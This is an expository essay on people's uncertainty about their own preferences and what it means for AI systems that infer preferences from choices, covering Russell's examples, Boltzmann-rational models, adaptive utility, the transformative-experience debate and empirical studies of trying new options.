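# Human preference uncertainty and what it means for machines that learn what people want

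## What it means not to know your own preferences

People often have to choose without knowing which option they would like better. A diner may never have tasted a dish on the menu, and a student may be unable to say which of two careers would suit her. Preference uncertainty means that a person is unsure how she ranks two outcomes, or ranks them in a way she would later take back. Economists and philosophers have long treated it as a puzzle about rational choice. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because engineers build machines that infer what a person wants from evidence and act on the result. These machines, called value-learning systems, can go wrong when the person they learn from is mistaken about her own preferences.

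*Human Compatible* (2019), by the University of California, Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, argues for machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences but which start out unsure what those are. It sets out the problem of not knowing your own preferences briefly, with three examples.

Russell's first example, on page 235, is the durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage. He had deliberately avoided tasting it before publication, so he did not know whether he would love it or hate it. Thinking harder would not have told him, but the question had an answer, which he could have found by eating some durian or perhaps by comparing his DNA with that of people who love or hate it.

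Russell's next example is the board game Go. Shown two positions, he cannot say which he would rather have, although he can see every stone and knows the rules. He is sure he wants to win, but he cannot follow each position through to its consequences.

In the last example, a careers counselor offers Alice, who is about to leave high school, a choice between "librarian" and "coal miner". She says she is uncertain, and Russell gives several reasons why. She does not know how she would feel about coal dust compared with book dust, she struggles to work out how she would make the best of either career, and she doubts whether the local mine will last.

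Russell describes "at least two kinds of preference uncertainty": epistemic (the durian) and computational (the Go positions). He adds that descriptions of real options usually have gaps, and his coal mine example introduces ordinary uncertainty about the world. Alice has all three kinds, which need separate names because doubt about a mine's future is epistemic too. Experiential uncertainty is not knowing whether you will like something because you have not tried it. Computational uncertainty is not knowing which option you prefer because working out what each leads to would take too much computation. Informational uncertainty is not knowing which option you prefer because you lack facts about the world or the options.

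The distinction between experiential and informational uncertainty depends partly on how the uncertainty is described. In a note to his seventh chapter, Russell points out that being unsure what I like is formally the same as being sure that I like likable things and unsure which things are likable. He calls this a trick for moving the uncertainty into the world, one that game theorists have used routinely since John Harsanyi's work in the 1960s. The separate names are still worth keeping because the remedies differ. Alice can look up the mine's reserves, but she may have to go underground to learn how she feels about coal dust. For the Go positions, she would need no new facts, only more time or a better calculator.

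### Preference, utility and choice

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. Outcomes can be as small as a pizza topping or as large as a whole future life, and they can include what happens to other people. Utility is a number assigned to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

Assigning numbers to preferences is useful when outcomes are uncertain. Early students of gambling compared bets by expected value, the average payout. By this rule, a 5 percent chance of $100, worth $5, is better than a 20 percent chance of $10, worth $2. In the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli noticed that the rule fails for large sums. Russell illustrates the failure, on page 22, with a choice between a certain $10 million and a 1 percent chance of $1,000,000,100. The gamble's expected value is one dollar higher, but he expects most readers to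 refuse it. When he asked his graduate students what chance of a billion dollars would match a sure ten million, they said about 50 percent. Bernoulli explained that people weigh utility, and that each extra dollar adds less of it. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a career as a librarian has a utility of 6 for Alice, and a career as a miner has a utility of 10 if the mine stays open and 2 if it closes early. If p is the probability that the mine stays open, mining has an expected utility of 10p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 8p, which is higher than the librarian's 6 when p is greater than one half. Alice's informational uncertainty is about p. Her experiential uncertainty is about whether mining would really have a utility of 10 for her if the mine stayed open. She also has computational uncertainty, because each utility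 covers decades of later decisions that she would have to plan out before she could put a number on them.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few axioms chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. One axiom is transitivity: if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer A to C. Someone who prefers plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage violates it, and whichever pizza she has, she would prefer another. Her preferences are inconsistent, which is different from being uncertain about them. She has no favorite among the three to discover, whereas Russell, who doesn't know whether he would like durian, holds that there is an answer.

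Nobody can observe a utility directly, so we have to infer it from what people say they want (their stated preferences) and what their choices suggest they want (their revealed preferences), either of which can mislead. *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) reports Russell's view that Midas's wish for everything he touched to turn to gold shows that "what we ask for is evidence for what we really want", but only evidence. Russell suggests that a useful robot would have asked Midas whether he meant to include his food, drink and relatives.

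### How a system infers utilities from choices

The main technique for inferring preferences from behavior is inverse reinforcement learning, which grew out of an attempt in 1997 by Russell and two colleagues to train a simulated insect to move like a real one. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a machine by rewarding it for good behavior, but they did not know what to reward because they did not know what a cockroach is optimizing. (A reward here is the utility gained at a single step, and the rewards add up over a sequence of steps.) While walking to the supermarket, Russell noticed how the slope and the cracked paving altered his gait, and he realized that they should learn the reward from the behavior, which they already had. He named the method inverse reinforcement learning. In its best-known early success, which Russell describes on page 192, Pieter Abbeel's group inferred what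 expert pilots of model helicopters were trying to do and flew the maneuvers better than the pilots did, because human hands are slow and make small errors.

In an everyday example from the same page, a robot named Robbie is trying to learn whether Harriet prefers aisle seats. The airline gives her a window seat, and she accepts it without looking at the seat map. If she cared much about having an aisle seat, she would have looked, so Robbie now assigns a higher probability to her being indifferent or preferring the window.

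To do this with numbers, the system needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's preferences and beliefs produce what she says and does. The usual one is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses better options more often than worse ones, as Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, set out:

P(a) = exp(β × u(a)) / sum of exp(β × u(b)) over every option b

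Here u(a) is the utility of option a, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is best for her. If two options have utilities 1 and 0 and β is 1, she picks the better one with probability e / (e + 1), or 73 percent of the time. With β at 0 she picks each option half the time, and with β at 5 she picks the better one more than 99 percent of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that statisticians know the same formula as the multinomial logit model or, for choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model. Jeon and colleagues also derive it as the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions when all you know about someone is how far her choices fall short of the best on average.

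The system then uses Bayes' rule to run the formula in reverse. It starts with a probability for each set of utilities the person might have, multiplies each by the chance that someone with those utilities would have chosen as she did, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Choosing from a menu is the simplest case, but Jeon and colleagues also treat giving a robot an instruction, pushing its arm aside and switching it off as choices among the things the person could have done. Stated and revealed preferences go through the same formula, so any fault in it affects both.

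Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses the formula. In RLHF, people compare pairs of a language model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), Boltzmann rationality is still the standard model of how people choose in these comparisons, usually with β fixed at a single value that represents how noisy the feedback is overall. The paper proposes adjusting β so that comparisons likely to reflect a bias count for less.

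### What goes wrong when the person does not know

The u in the formula is the person's true utility. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) point out that this assumes the person "knows the value of actions", at least well enough to pick the best ones apart from occasional slips. Someone who doesn't know has to choose by her own estimate of u, which the system then infers and treats as her true utility. If her errors varied randomly from one choice to the next, β could account for them and more data would average them out, but a mistaken belief tends to bias every choice in the same direction.

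The simplest example is experiential uncertainty. Suppose Harriet has never tried durian and is convinced that she would hate it. The system starts with even odds on whether durian is worth 1 to her and an apple 0, or the reverse. With β at 1, each time she takes the apple, the odds that she prefers apples are multiplied by e, about 2.7. After one refusal of durian the system is 73 percent confident that she prefers apples, and after five it is over 99 percent confident. Yet in Russell's version of the story, on page 237, someone slips durian into her fruit salad and she finds it sublime. The system was overconfident because it counted each refusal as separate evidence, when all five came from the same untested guess.

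Computational uncertainty produces systematic errors. When the Go champion Lee Sedol lost to the program AlphaGo, he played at least one move that guaranteed his defeat, and AlphaGo could in some cases detect this. Inferring that he wanted to lose would be absurd. A low β lets the system treat the move as noise, but a single β for the whole game then forces it to treat his easy, excellent moves as equally noisy. People err more on hard problems, and on some hard problems most of them make the same error. Russell argues on page 233 that to interpret such a move properly, a machine has to understand something of the thinking that produced it.

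Alice's invented utilities can illustrate informational uncertainty. Suppose she believes there is a 90 percent chance that the mine will stay open. Mining then has an expected utility of 9.2 for her, against 6 for the library, and with β at 1 she will choose mining about 96 percent of the time. But suppose the owners have already decided to close the mine early, so mining's true utility to her is 2. A system that has this information, and assumes that Alice has it too, would predict that she chooses mining less than 2 percent of the time. When she chooses it, the system will revise its estimate of her utilities and may infer that she hardly minds losing her job.

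The obvious fix is to infer Alice's beliefs along with her preferences, but then several combinations of the two will fit the same behavior. She may expect the mine to last, or she may be content with a short career. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built such a system and warn that a few observed actions are often not enough to identify one set of preferences. Beliefs also affect the feedback people give machines. In the human study in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people's preferences between pieces of an AI agent's behavior changed depending on what the researchers had primed them to believe about the agent's abilities.

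More data does not make up for a bad model of the human. In a note on page 317, Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, who has ruled out any value below 25 cents for one of Harriet's paperclips. She values them at less, and keeps declining to swap a staple for four of them. Robbie treats each refusal as a mistake. The mistake would be smallest if her value were exactly 25 cents, so he grows more certain of that wrong figure with each refusal. A system that assumes people never hold mistaken beliefs has the same problem.

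### Choices as evidence, and Russell's claim

All this assumes that a person's choices can differ from her preferences. Russell thinks they can. He writes on page 236 that choices between sketchily described options provide "indirect evidence of underlying preferences" and do not make up those preferences. A strict reading of revealed preference disagrees. It defines preferring the apple as choosing it, so Harriet is not wrong about durian until she changes what she picks. By a preference, Russell means how a person would rank two future lives if she could experience each in full. He still connects preference to choice, saying on page 177 that a preference with no effect on any choice, actual or hypothetical, would probably be meaningless. On his account, a choice can be a mistake if it differs from the one the person would make after experiencing both lives in full, which nobody can arrange.

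Russell concludes on page 237 that the uncertainty people may have about their own preferences "does not cause any particular problems" for building machines that satisfy those preferences, a claim that needs testing. He argues briefly that Robbie reduces his uncertainty by watching Harriet, while Harriet reduces hers by noticing her own reactions to things. Robbie may even be less uncertain than she is. If he can detect that she has a strong genetic predisposition to despise durian, for example, he knows her taste before she does. Russell adds, citing Chan and colleagues, that algorithms that allow for both uncertainties already exist. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* makes a similar point about assistance games, his formal model of a robot that serves a person without at first knowing what she wants. The basic version assumes that the person does know, and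 researchers have extended it to people who do not.

This is plausible as a claim about what objective to give a machine. "Satisfy Harriet's preferences" is still a sensible instruction when Harriet is unsure what they are, provided she has preferences to be unsure about. Russell thinks she does, "based on who you are now", but in his notes he raises cases where this may not hold. He mentions people whose preferences "have not yet been formed", and he cites the philosopher Laurie Paul, who had already used the durian example in her book on transformative experience and who thinks this kind of uncertainty is fatal to standard decision theory. In the main text, Russell distinguishes learning more about a preference one already has from coming to have a different one, and admits that the two can be hard to tell apart.

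The claim is much less secure when it is about what machines can learn in practice, because everything then depends on the model of the human. Russell himself calls understanding human cognition well enough to recover preferences from behavior "a very serious research problem". *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which he later co-wrote, describes the assumption that people act almost optimally as "a big limitation" of inverse reinforcement learning. Its example is a film recommender whose user is still trying out genres and hasn't yet discovered that she likes thrillers best.

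## Preferences that can only be found out by trying

A film viewer who has not yet discovered thrillers and a diner who has never tasted durian both have experiential uncertainty, which they cannot remove by thinking harder. Standard decision theory does not account for what they would learn about their preferences by trying these things. Cyert and DeGroot (1987) point out in *Adaptive Utility* that it lets a person change her probabilities when new information arrives, but not her utilities.

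People learn how much they like things by trying them. In *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, Houlding (2008) asks why anyone would test-drive a car, or why companies would hand out free samples, if buyers already knew how much they liked everything. Houlding quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who described an organism that "does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten cheese".

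### Probabilities over one's own tastes

In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed a model they called adaptive utility, in which a person is uncertain about her own tastes. She assigns a probability to each utility function she might have. As she consumes things and notices how much she enjoys them, she revises those probabilities by Bayes' rule.

Houlding uses the letter θ for a possible set of tastes. The adaptive utility of a reward r is its average utility over all of them:

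adaptive utility of r = sum over every θ of P(θ) × u(r | θ)

Here P(θ) is the probability the person assigns to having tastes θ, and u(r | θ) is how much she would value r if she had them. Houlding's running example is a shopper choosing between an apple and a banana. She has eaten many apples but no bananas. She can look at the banana, smell it and ask her friends about it, but she has to buy it before she can taste it. What she learns changes P(θ) but not θ, because Houlding assumes that her true tastes do not depend on her views or wishes. So the theory describes preference update, in which she learns more about a preference she already has.

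If the shopper will choose only once, the theory adds nothing, because she acts just as she would if the average were her known utility. The theory matters when she will choose again, because she can use what she learns from the first choice in later ones. The best first choice may then be one she expects to enjoy less.

### When a fruit is worth trying

Suppose someone comes across a new fruit. If she turns out to like it, each meal of it is worth +10 to her, and if she doesn't, −4. Her usual fruit is worth 0, and she thinks she has a 20 percent chance of liking the new one. For a single meal, the new fruit has an expected value of

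0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−4) = −1.2

so she should eat what she usually eats. Now give her two meals. She can try the new fruit at the first, then eat it again if she liked it and go back to the usual one if she didn't. This plan is worth

−1.2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = +0.8

which beats two helpings of the usual fruit. The trial costs her 1.2 on average and brings in an average of 2 at every later meal, so over ten meals the plan is worth 16.8. The more meals she has ahead of her, the less hopeful she needs to be before trying something. For one meal, the new fruit is the better choice only if her chance of liking it is above 2 in 7, or about 29 percent. For two meals the threshold is 1 in 6, and for thirty it is 1.3 percent.

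These calculations assume that one taste shows for certain whether she likes the fruit, but first impressions are often less reliable. If hers is right only 80 percent of the time, a good first impression raises the probability that she likes the fruit to only one half, and the two-meal plan is worth −0.24. With a third meal, trying the fruit becomes worthwhile again, at about +0.9.

A short-sighted person, who judges each meal by itself, never tries the new fruit. She calculates that trying it has an expected value of −1.2, so she orders the usual fruit, learns nothing and makes the same calculation the next day. If she would have loved the new fruit, she forgoes 10 at every meal and never finds out.

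A value-learning system that assumes she knows her own tastes will misread her refusals, as it misread Harriet's. With β at 1, it gives someone who likes the fruit about a 1 in 22,000 chance of refusing it, and someone who dislikes it a 98 percent chance. If the system starts with a 20 percent probability that she likes the fruit, a single refusal lowers it to less than 1 in 80,000. But the refusal gives no information about her taste, because she would have refused whether she likes the fruit or not. It shows only that she put her chance of liking it below 29 percent.

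The far-sighted person can mislead the same system in the other direction. She orders a fruit she expects to dislike, and the system infers that she likes it. Her second order is better evidence, because by then she has tasted the fruit. The bandit models of Chan and colleagues, in which a person learns what options are worth by choosing them, therefore have to keep track of what she has already tried.

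### What Russell's rewriting hides

Russell's trick is to move the uncertainty into the world, so that a person is unsure only about which things are likable. The 0.2 and 0.8 become probabilities about the fruit, and the arithmetic stays the same, so a separate theory of uncertain preferences seems unnecessary. The trick also lets her apply what decision theorists know about gathering information to her own tastes, but it makes three features of the problem harder to see.

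Whether a durian is likable depends on both the fruit and the person eating it. Its sugar content is the same for everyone, but only some people like it, and two diners can share a durian, disagree about it and both be right. If one of them is Harriet, the full property is "likable by Harriet", and chemical tests on the fruit alone will not reveal it. A system that recorded likability as a fact about durians would apply Harriet's opinion to people who don't share her taste.

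The answer also depends on the choice of scale. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem fixes a person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. Doubling every number in a single utility function therefore changes none of the person's choices, but when there are two possible utility functions, doubling the numbers in only one of them can reverse the answer. Suppose we double the numbers in the case where she likes the fruit, so that +10 becomes +20 and the usual fruit stays at 0. That case still describes the same preferences, but the value of a single meal rises from −1.2 to 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × (−4) = +0.8, so she should eat the new fruit.

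Someone unsure about her tastes has to decide how much loving a fruit with one set of tastes counts against hating it with another. Uncertainty about the weather doesn't raise this problem, because she judges rain and sunshine by the same utilities. For Houlding, utilities under different tastes are comparable only if they match her choices between hypothetical gambles that settle both what she gets and which tastes she has, and nobody can play such a gamble. The computer scientist Craig Boutilier instead assumes that the best and worst outcomes are the same under every possible set of tastes, and uses those two outcomes to fix the scale. Houlding calls this a strong assumption and constructs a common scale without it.

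The rewriting also assumes that whether someone likes durian is settled before she first tries it. If eating it several times makes her like it, her preference changed, and there was no earlier fact for her to discover. Cyert and DeGroot blurred the distinction between discovering a preference and changing one. They argued that adaptive utility could account for fads, since consumers drop products as their beliefs about their own preferences change. Houlding replies that fads more likely come from real changes in taste. Houlding is also unconvinced by their use of the theory to explain the Allais paradox, in which many people make a pair of choices between gambles that fits no single utility function. Learning could explain those choices only if merely being offered the gambles taught people something about their tastes.

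### Paul's argument

All these calculations start from a list of what the new experience might be worth. Laurie Paul, the philosopher whom Russell cites, argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that for some experiences people cannot fill in the numbers in the way rational choice requires. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey article that shares its title with the book, sets out her reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

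1. To choose rationally, you assign a value to each possible outcome, weight the values by their probabilities and take the option with the highest total.
2. In many personal choices, part of an outcome's value is its subjective value, which depends on what living through it is like for you. This part can be large enough to outweigh everything else you know about the outcome.
3. You find out an outcome's subjective value by imagining yourself in it.
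4. You cannot accurately imagine a kind of experience that you have never had.
5. So if an option may lead to such an experience, you cannot work out its expected value, and you cannot choose rationally on the basis of what it would be like.

Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, describes the result as "a hole where we'd normally plug in the value" of having the experience.

Durian is the mildest case. Someone who has never eaten it cannot imagine the taste, so the fourth premise seems true of her. But little is at stake, and she can find out whether she likes it with one bite. In Paul's most vivid example, you have a chance to become a vampire, and the change is permanent. You cannot imagine a vampire's life from the inside or try it for a week. You could ask vampires, but all of them have made the irreversible choice, which may well have shaped what they now think of it.

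Paul thinks the choice to become a parent has the same structure as the vampire choice. People commonly decide whether to have a child by imagining life as a parent, but she thinks someone who has never been a parent cannot imagine it. Paul (2015), in *Transformative Choice*, holds that you cannot make this decision rationally if you base it on what you think being a parent would be like for you, though she leaves room for other reasons, such as wanting an heir.

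Becoming a vampire or a parent involves two separate difficulties. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what you value. Trying durian is normally transformative only in the first way. Richard Pettigrew's *Transformative experience and decision theory* (2015) gives an example of the second without the first. Someone considering adoption knows that it would give her more time with family and less with friends. She also knows exactly how it would change her: she would come to care more about time with family and less about time with friends. She would therefore rank adoption higher by the values she would have afterwards than by her present ones. She has no facts left to discover, but she still does not know which values to choose by. Assigning probabilities to fixed tastes does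 not settle this, because her preferences themselves would change.

Some people can reject Paul's first premise. Many economists and decision theorists think utilities only summarize a person's preferences, so she need not consult her utilities before choosing. Villiger explains that, on this view, deciding to become a parent is rational as long as the person's preferences are consistent. Others ask only whether the choice maximized expected utility. By that test, someone who decided to try for a child because it rained on her birthday could have chosen rationally. Russell cannot easily adopt the first view, because he holds that a person's choices can differ from her preferences.

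Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery, by asking whether you want to find out what being a parent is like, however good or bad it proves to be. Villiger reports that this persuaded few of Paul's colleagues. If the unknown subjective value of an outcome can outweigh all its other values, it can outweigh the value of discovery too. The solution also does little to help someone choose between two untried lives, because Alice would make discoveries both in the library and down the mine.

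### Pettigrew's reply

Pettigrew argues that a person who doesn't know her utilities can still choose rationally. He has never eaten Vegemite, and he imagines a bet on a coin toss in which he wins a piece of toast with Vegemite if the coin lands heads and loses £1 if it lands tails. He doesn't know what the toast is worth to him, so he divides the possible states of the world more finely, to include facts about his own utilities. "Heads" becomes "heads, and I like Vegemite" and "heads, and I dislike it". He then knows the utility in every state, and the probabilities he gives the states reflect his uncertainty about whether he likes Vegemite.

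Suppose losing the pound is worth −1 to him, and the toast is worth +4 if he likes it and −2 if he does not. If he has a 40 percent chance of liking it, the bet is worth 0.5 × (0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 2) − 0.5, or −0.3, so he should decline. If the chance is 60 percent, the bet is worth +0.3, so he should accept. The new fruit was the same kind of problem.

This is also Russell's rewriting, used here to answer Paul. In a later paper, Pettigrew calls it the fine-graining response and notes that several other philosophers have given similar ones. The possible values of a utility function are just numbers, so a person can gather evidence about the hypothesis "this is worth +4 to me" without having to imagine the taste of Vegemite.

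Evidence about how someone will value a new kind of experience comes mostly from other people. Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample from a population he belongs to, in which 70 percent assign a high utility to being a parent and 30 percent assign a low one. If he knew nothing else, he might reasonably put his own chance of assigning it a high utility at 70 percent.

Paul objects that such a choice would not be authentic. She thinks that people want to choose by examining their own preferences from the inside, and that someone who relies on statistics about others is deferring to them, like someone who follows a moral code they don't accept. Pettigrew answers that he would disregard the 70 percent figure if he learned that the people in the survey had utterly different tastes from his in everything else. Someone who was merely deferring to the majority would have no reason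 to disregard it, so he must be using the survey to find out about himself.

Pettigrew seems to be right about this, but Paul's requirement is stronger than his answer allows for. According to Villiger, Paul would not count a choice as authentic even if the person choosing knew the outcome's subjective value exactly, unless they had learned it by imagining the outcome. The objection then no longer concerns ignorance, and it would apply equally to Russell's robot, which might know from Harriet's genes that she would despise durian. If Harriet turned down the fruit on the robot's advice, she would avoid an unpleasant taste but, on Paul's view, still fail to choose authentically. People may reasonably care about this when deciding whether to have children, but it is hard to see why they should care about it when choosing what to eat.

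The more serious objections concern the quality of the evidence. A survey of parents leaves out people who never had children, and many of those it includes became parents because they expected to like it. If parenthood changes what people value, their answers also reflect their new values, and Pettigrew's 70 percent is partly a forecast of what he would come to think. The problem of scale returns as well, because one person's "high utility" need not match another's. Villiger also mentions the argument that new experiences are a case of a wider problem, in which a person's options may have outcomes that have not occurred to her. She can still assign numbers to such an experience, but she will have little reason to trust them. These objections show that her probabilities may be rough and that other people's reports are more informative for some experiences than for others, but they do not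 show that she cannot assign probabilities.

### Relying on a stranger's report

*The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009) describes two experiments with students that tested how useful such reports are. In the first, women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a male student. According to *Time*, some of them saw the man's photograph and a short profile with his age, height, hometown and favorite film, book and song. The others saw only how another woman had rated her own date with the same man, on a scale from 1 to 100. In the second experiment, students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them.

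In both experiments, the students who knew only how someone else had reacted made more accurate predictions. Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* reports an improvement of 30 to 60 percent. Both the participants and independent judges expected information about the event itself to be the better guide.

The samples were small, with 25 students in the speed-dating experiment and 88 in the other. A summary of Harvard research that the National Science Foundation funded from 2010 reports that the result held up in a Korean sample. It adds that people trust a friend's report more than a stranger's, although the two were equally useful.

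These results favor Pettigrew, but only for a certain kind of experience. One woman's rating can predict another's enjoyment if some men are better company than others and most women agree about which. People disagree about durian. Suppose everyone already knows that 20 percent of people love it, and that those people have nothing else in common. Learning that one stranger loved it would then give you no information about whether you would. Her report would help only if you had reason to think that your tastes were similar, and finding that out takes data on many people and many foods. Being evaluated by a peer is also very different from raising a child, and the students had no reason to think that a five-minute date would change what they valued.

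The case for using other people's reports also depends on how badly people predict their own feelings. Psychologists call this kind of prediction affective forecasting, and they disagree about how accurate it is. Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued for years that people make large and regular errors, and Levine and colleagues challenged that conclusion in 2012. Paul's argument depends on whether people forecast worse for new experiences than for familiar ones. Villiger cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is some evidence against her fourth premise, which implies that people should do much worse when they have nothing to draw on. Several philosophers suggest that people do no worse because most new experiences partly resemble old ones. Someone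 who has looked after a nephew has some idea of parenthood, even if nobody has any idea of being a vampire. However, the meta-analysis's finding would also hold if people forecast both kinds of outcome badly.

### Trying too little

People who doubt their own forecasts can also try things and see. The fruit calculation suggests that a sensible person would do this often, at least when she loses little by trying and will face the same choice many times. The evidence on whether people do so is mixed.

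Houlding describes a study by Erdem and Keane, who compared two models of how roughly 3,000 American households bought liquid laundry detergent over three years. In one model, shoppers bought whichever brand looked best at the time. In the other, they also considered what they might learn from trying an unfamiliar brand. The second model fitted the purchases slightly better, so these shoppers may have been a little more far-sighted than the person who never tries the fruit.

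A larger test came from a strike on the London Underground, which closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of February 5 and 6, 2014, and forced many commuters to find another way to work. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters before, during and after the strike. Every station was open again by February 7, so commuters who had already been using their best route could go back to it. Those who stayed with a new route had presumably found something better.

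Some commuters kept their new journeys after the strike. Larcom and colleagues looked at 6,946 people who had made exactly the same morning journey on every working day in the sample before the strike, and compared those who changed their journey during the strike with those who did not. On February 14, the share making a different journey from their old one was 5.4 percentage points higher among those who had changed during the strike. Their average travel time also fell by about 1 percent more than that of the others, or about 20 seconds on a 32-minute journey.

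The figure of 5.4 points may be too high, because the people who changed journeys during the strike may have been more flexible to begin with. When Larcom and colleagues instead compared commuters whose usual first or last station had closed with everyone else, the difference was 2.6 points. They think this figure is too low, because the comparison doesn't count people whose interchange station closed as affected. The records also end on February 15, so they don't show how many people were still using their new routes a few months later.

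Staying with a familiar route can be rational if trying others involves a large enough loss. Larcom and colleagues tested this with a rule from the economics of search, which is to keep trying new options as long as the expected gain is greater than the loss from a trial. In the two-meal fruit example, the expected gain was 2 and the loss was 1.2. They valued a saving of 40 seconds a day over four years at about £380. A commuter who followed the rule and still didn't experiment would therefore have to find one day on a new route as bad as losing £380, which they consider implausible.

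That sum depends on another study's estimate that cutting 44 minutes from a daily commute is worth 35 percent of a month's income, and on the assumption that commuters knew how much they stood to gain on average. Larcom and colleagues suggest that commuters may have been too pessimistic about the alternatives. If so, they made the same kind of mistake as Harriet, who was convinced she would hate durian. In the abstract of the version published in 2017, Larcom and colleagues are a little more cautious, writing that search costs "alone" are unlikely to explain the behavior.

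The commuters could have resolved some of their uncertainty by looking up distances. The effect was stronger where the Underground map distorts distances more, which suggests that some people had misjudged how far apart stations were. They would have had more trouble looking up how crowded a train feels at eight in the morning, or whether the walk at the other end is pleasant.

In *Heads or Tails* (2020), the economist Steven Levitt studied bigger decisions. He set up a website where people who could not decide whether to make a change, such as leaving a job or ending a relationship, could toss a virtual coin. In most cases, heads meant making the change. Levitt collected 22,511 usable tosses and surveyed the users two and six months later. For important decisions, heads raised the proportion of people who made the change by about 11 percentage points.

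Because the coin toss was random, the people who got heads and those who got tails should have been alike on average beforehand. Levitt divided the difference in the two groups' later happiness by the difference in the share of each group that made the change. This estimates how much the change affected people whose decision the coin swayed. For important decisions, making the change raised happiness after six months by 2.15 points on a ten-point scale, with a standard error of 0.65. After two months the estimate was 0.55, too small to distinguish from zero. For less important decisions, such as whether to dye one's hair, he found no clear effect at either time.

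People who are torn between two options and judge both correctly should, on average, be about equally happy with either. Levitt's participants were happier when they made the change, and he concludes that people may be too cautious about important decisions. The 2.15 points should not be taken too literally, because they come from dividing by 0.11. The implied difference between those who got heads and those who got tails is only about a quarter of a point. Most participants did not complete the six-month survey, though for the important decisions Levitt found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply. The participants were also unusual, mainly followers of his *Freakonomics* work who were willing to use a coin toss to help them make decisions as important as those about their marriages.

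Even if the effect is real, it could have several explanations. Some participants may have underestimated how much they would like their new lives, which would be experiential uncertainty combined with excessive pessimism. Others may have expected to be happier but stayed because leaving was frightening or unpleasant. Still others may have come to value different things after they left, so the change looked better afterwards than it could have before.

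## Preferences that are too costly to work out

Trying things can show people what they like, but it would do little to help Russell compare his two Go positions, because he lacks only the result of a calculation too long for him to carry out.

When a Go player cannot work out which of two positions he prefers, his computational uncertainty is about means rather than ends. He wants to win, so he prefers whichever position gives him the better chance of winning. A strong Go program can estimate which one he would choose after a full analysis, even if it has no other information about him.

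But if he has to play the position out himself, the program also needs a model of how he plays. Suppose a perfect player could win one position, but only by finding thirty exact moves, while the other is a theoretical loss that an ordinary opponent would almost never exploit. Against such an opponent, he would rather have the theoretical loss.

### When the ends need weighing too

Alice's choice between the library and the mine is harder. Suppose a machine described both careers to her in full, including the hours, the pay, the friendships and the state of her lungs at sixty. She might still not know which she preferred, because she would have to weigh things like the pay and her lungs against each other, and a life has no equivalent of winning in Go to settle the comparison.

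Part of weighing options is computation. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) distinguish understanding what each option leads to from choosing among the options. They point out that applying one's own preferences can take so much effort that people settle for a rough approximation. This happens even in small decisions. In *A Note on "When Are Decisions Improvable?"*, Enke and Graeber (2026) write that they are unsure what guaranteed payment they would consider as good as a 75 percent chance of $80, even though they know everything about the gamble.

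But Alice may also have no settled view of how much pay would make up for damaged lungs, and may form one only when asked. One way to tell the difference is to imagine her working through the decision several times, with the same facts and unlimited patience. Her uncertainty was computational if she always reached the same answer, but more calculation would not settle the matter if her answer depended on which career she considered first.

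### Why ordinary probability theory does not fit

Ordinary probability theory rules out describing Russell as 60 percent confident that the first position is a win, though that description seems natural. The theory requires anyone who is certain of some statements to be certain of everything that follows from them, an assumption that philosophers call logical omniscience. The rules and the stones determine whether perfect play wins from a given position, so his probability should be 1 or 0. By the same standard, nobody who knows the definition of pi could be 10 percent confident that its millionth digit is a 7.

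The theory also doesn't account for thinking. Under Bayes' rule, a person changes their probabilities when they get new evidence. Russell gets no new evidence about the stones by studying the board for an hour, but he should still end up with a better opinion than he started with.

A common fix is to treat the result of a calculation as if it were an observation. The British statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about probabilities that change through thought alone, took this approach. A person assigns probabilities to the possible results before doing the calculation, then updates on the one she gets. Her probabilities may contradict one another without her noticing, but this approach lets her ask whether a calculation is worth doing.

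### What an hour of thought is worth

Good argued that a rational person should take into account the time and effort that thinking takes. In 1991 Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a way for computer programs to choose which calculations to run. The value of a computation is how much it can be expected to improve a person's decision. This is similar to the value of information, except that the improvement comes from a calculation instead of a new fact.

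Suppose Alice estimates that plan A is worth 5 to her and plan B is worth 4. An hour's thought would show her whether B is really worth 10, to which she gives a probability of 0.25, or only 2. If she chooses now, she takes A and expects 5. If she thinks first, she will take B when it proves to be worth 10 and keep A otherwise, so she can expect

0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 5 = 6.25

The hour of thinking is worth 1.25, so she should spend it only if she would give up less than that by doing so. Thinking is worth something only if it could change her choice. If she could learn only that B was worth 4.5 or 3.5, she would take A either way.

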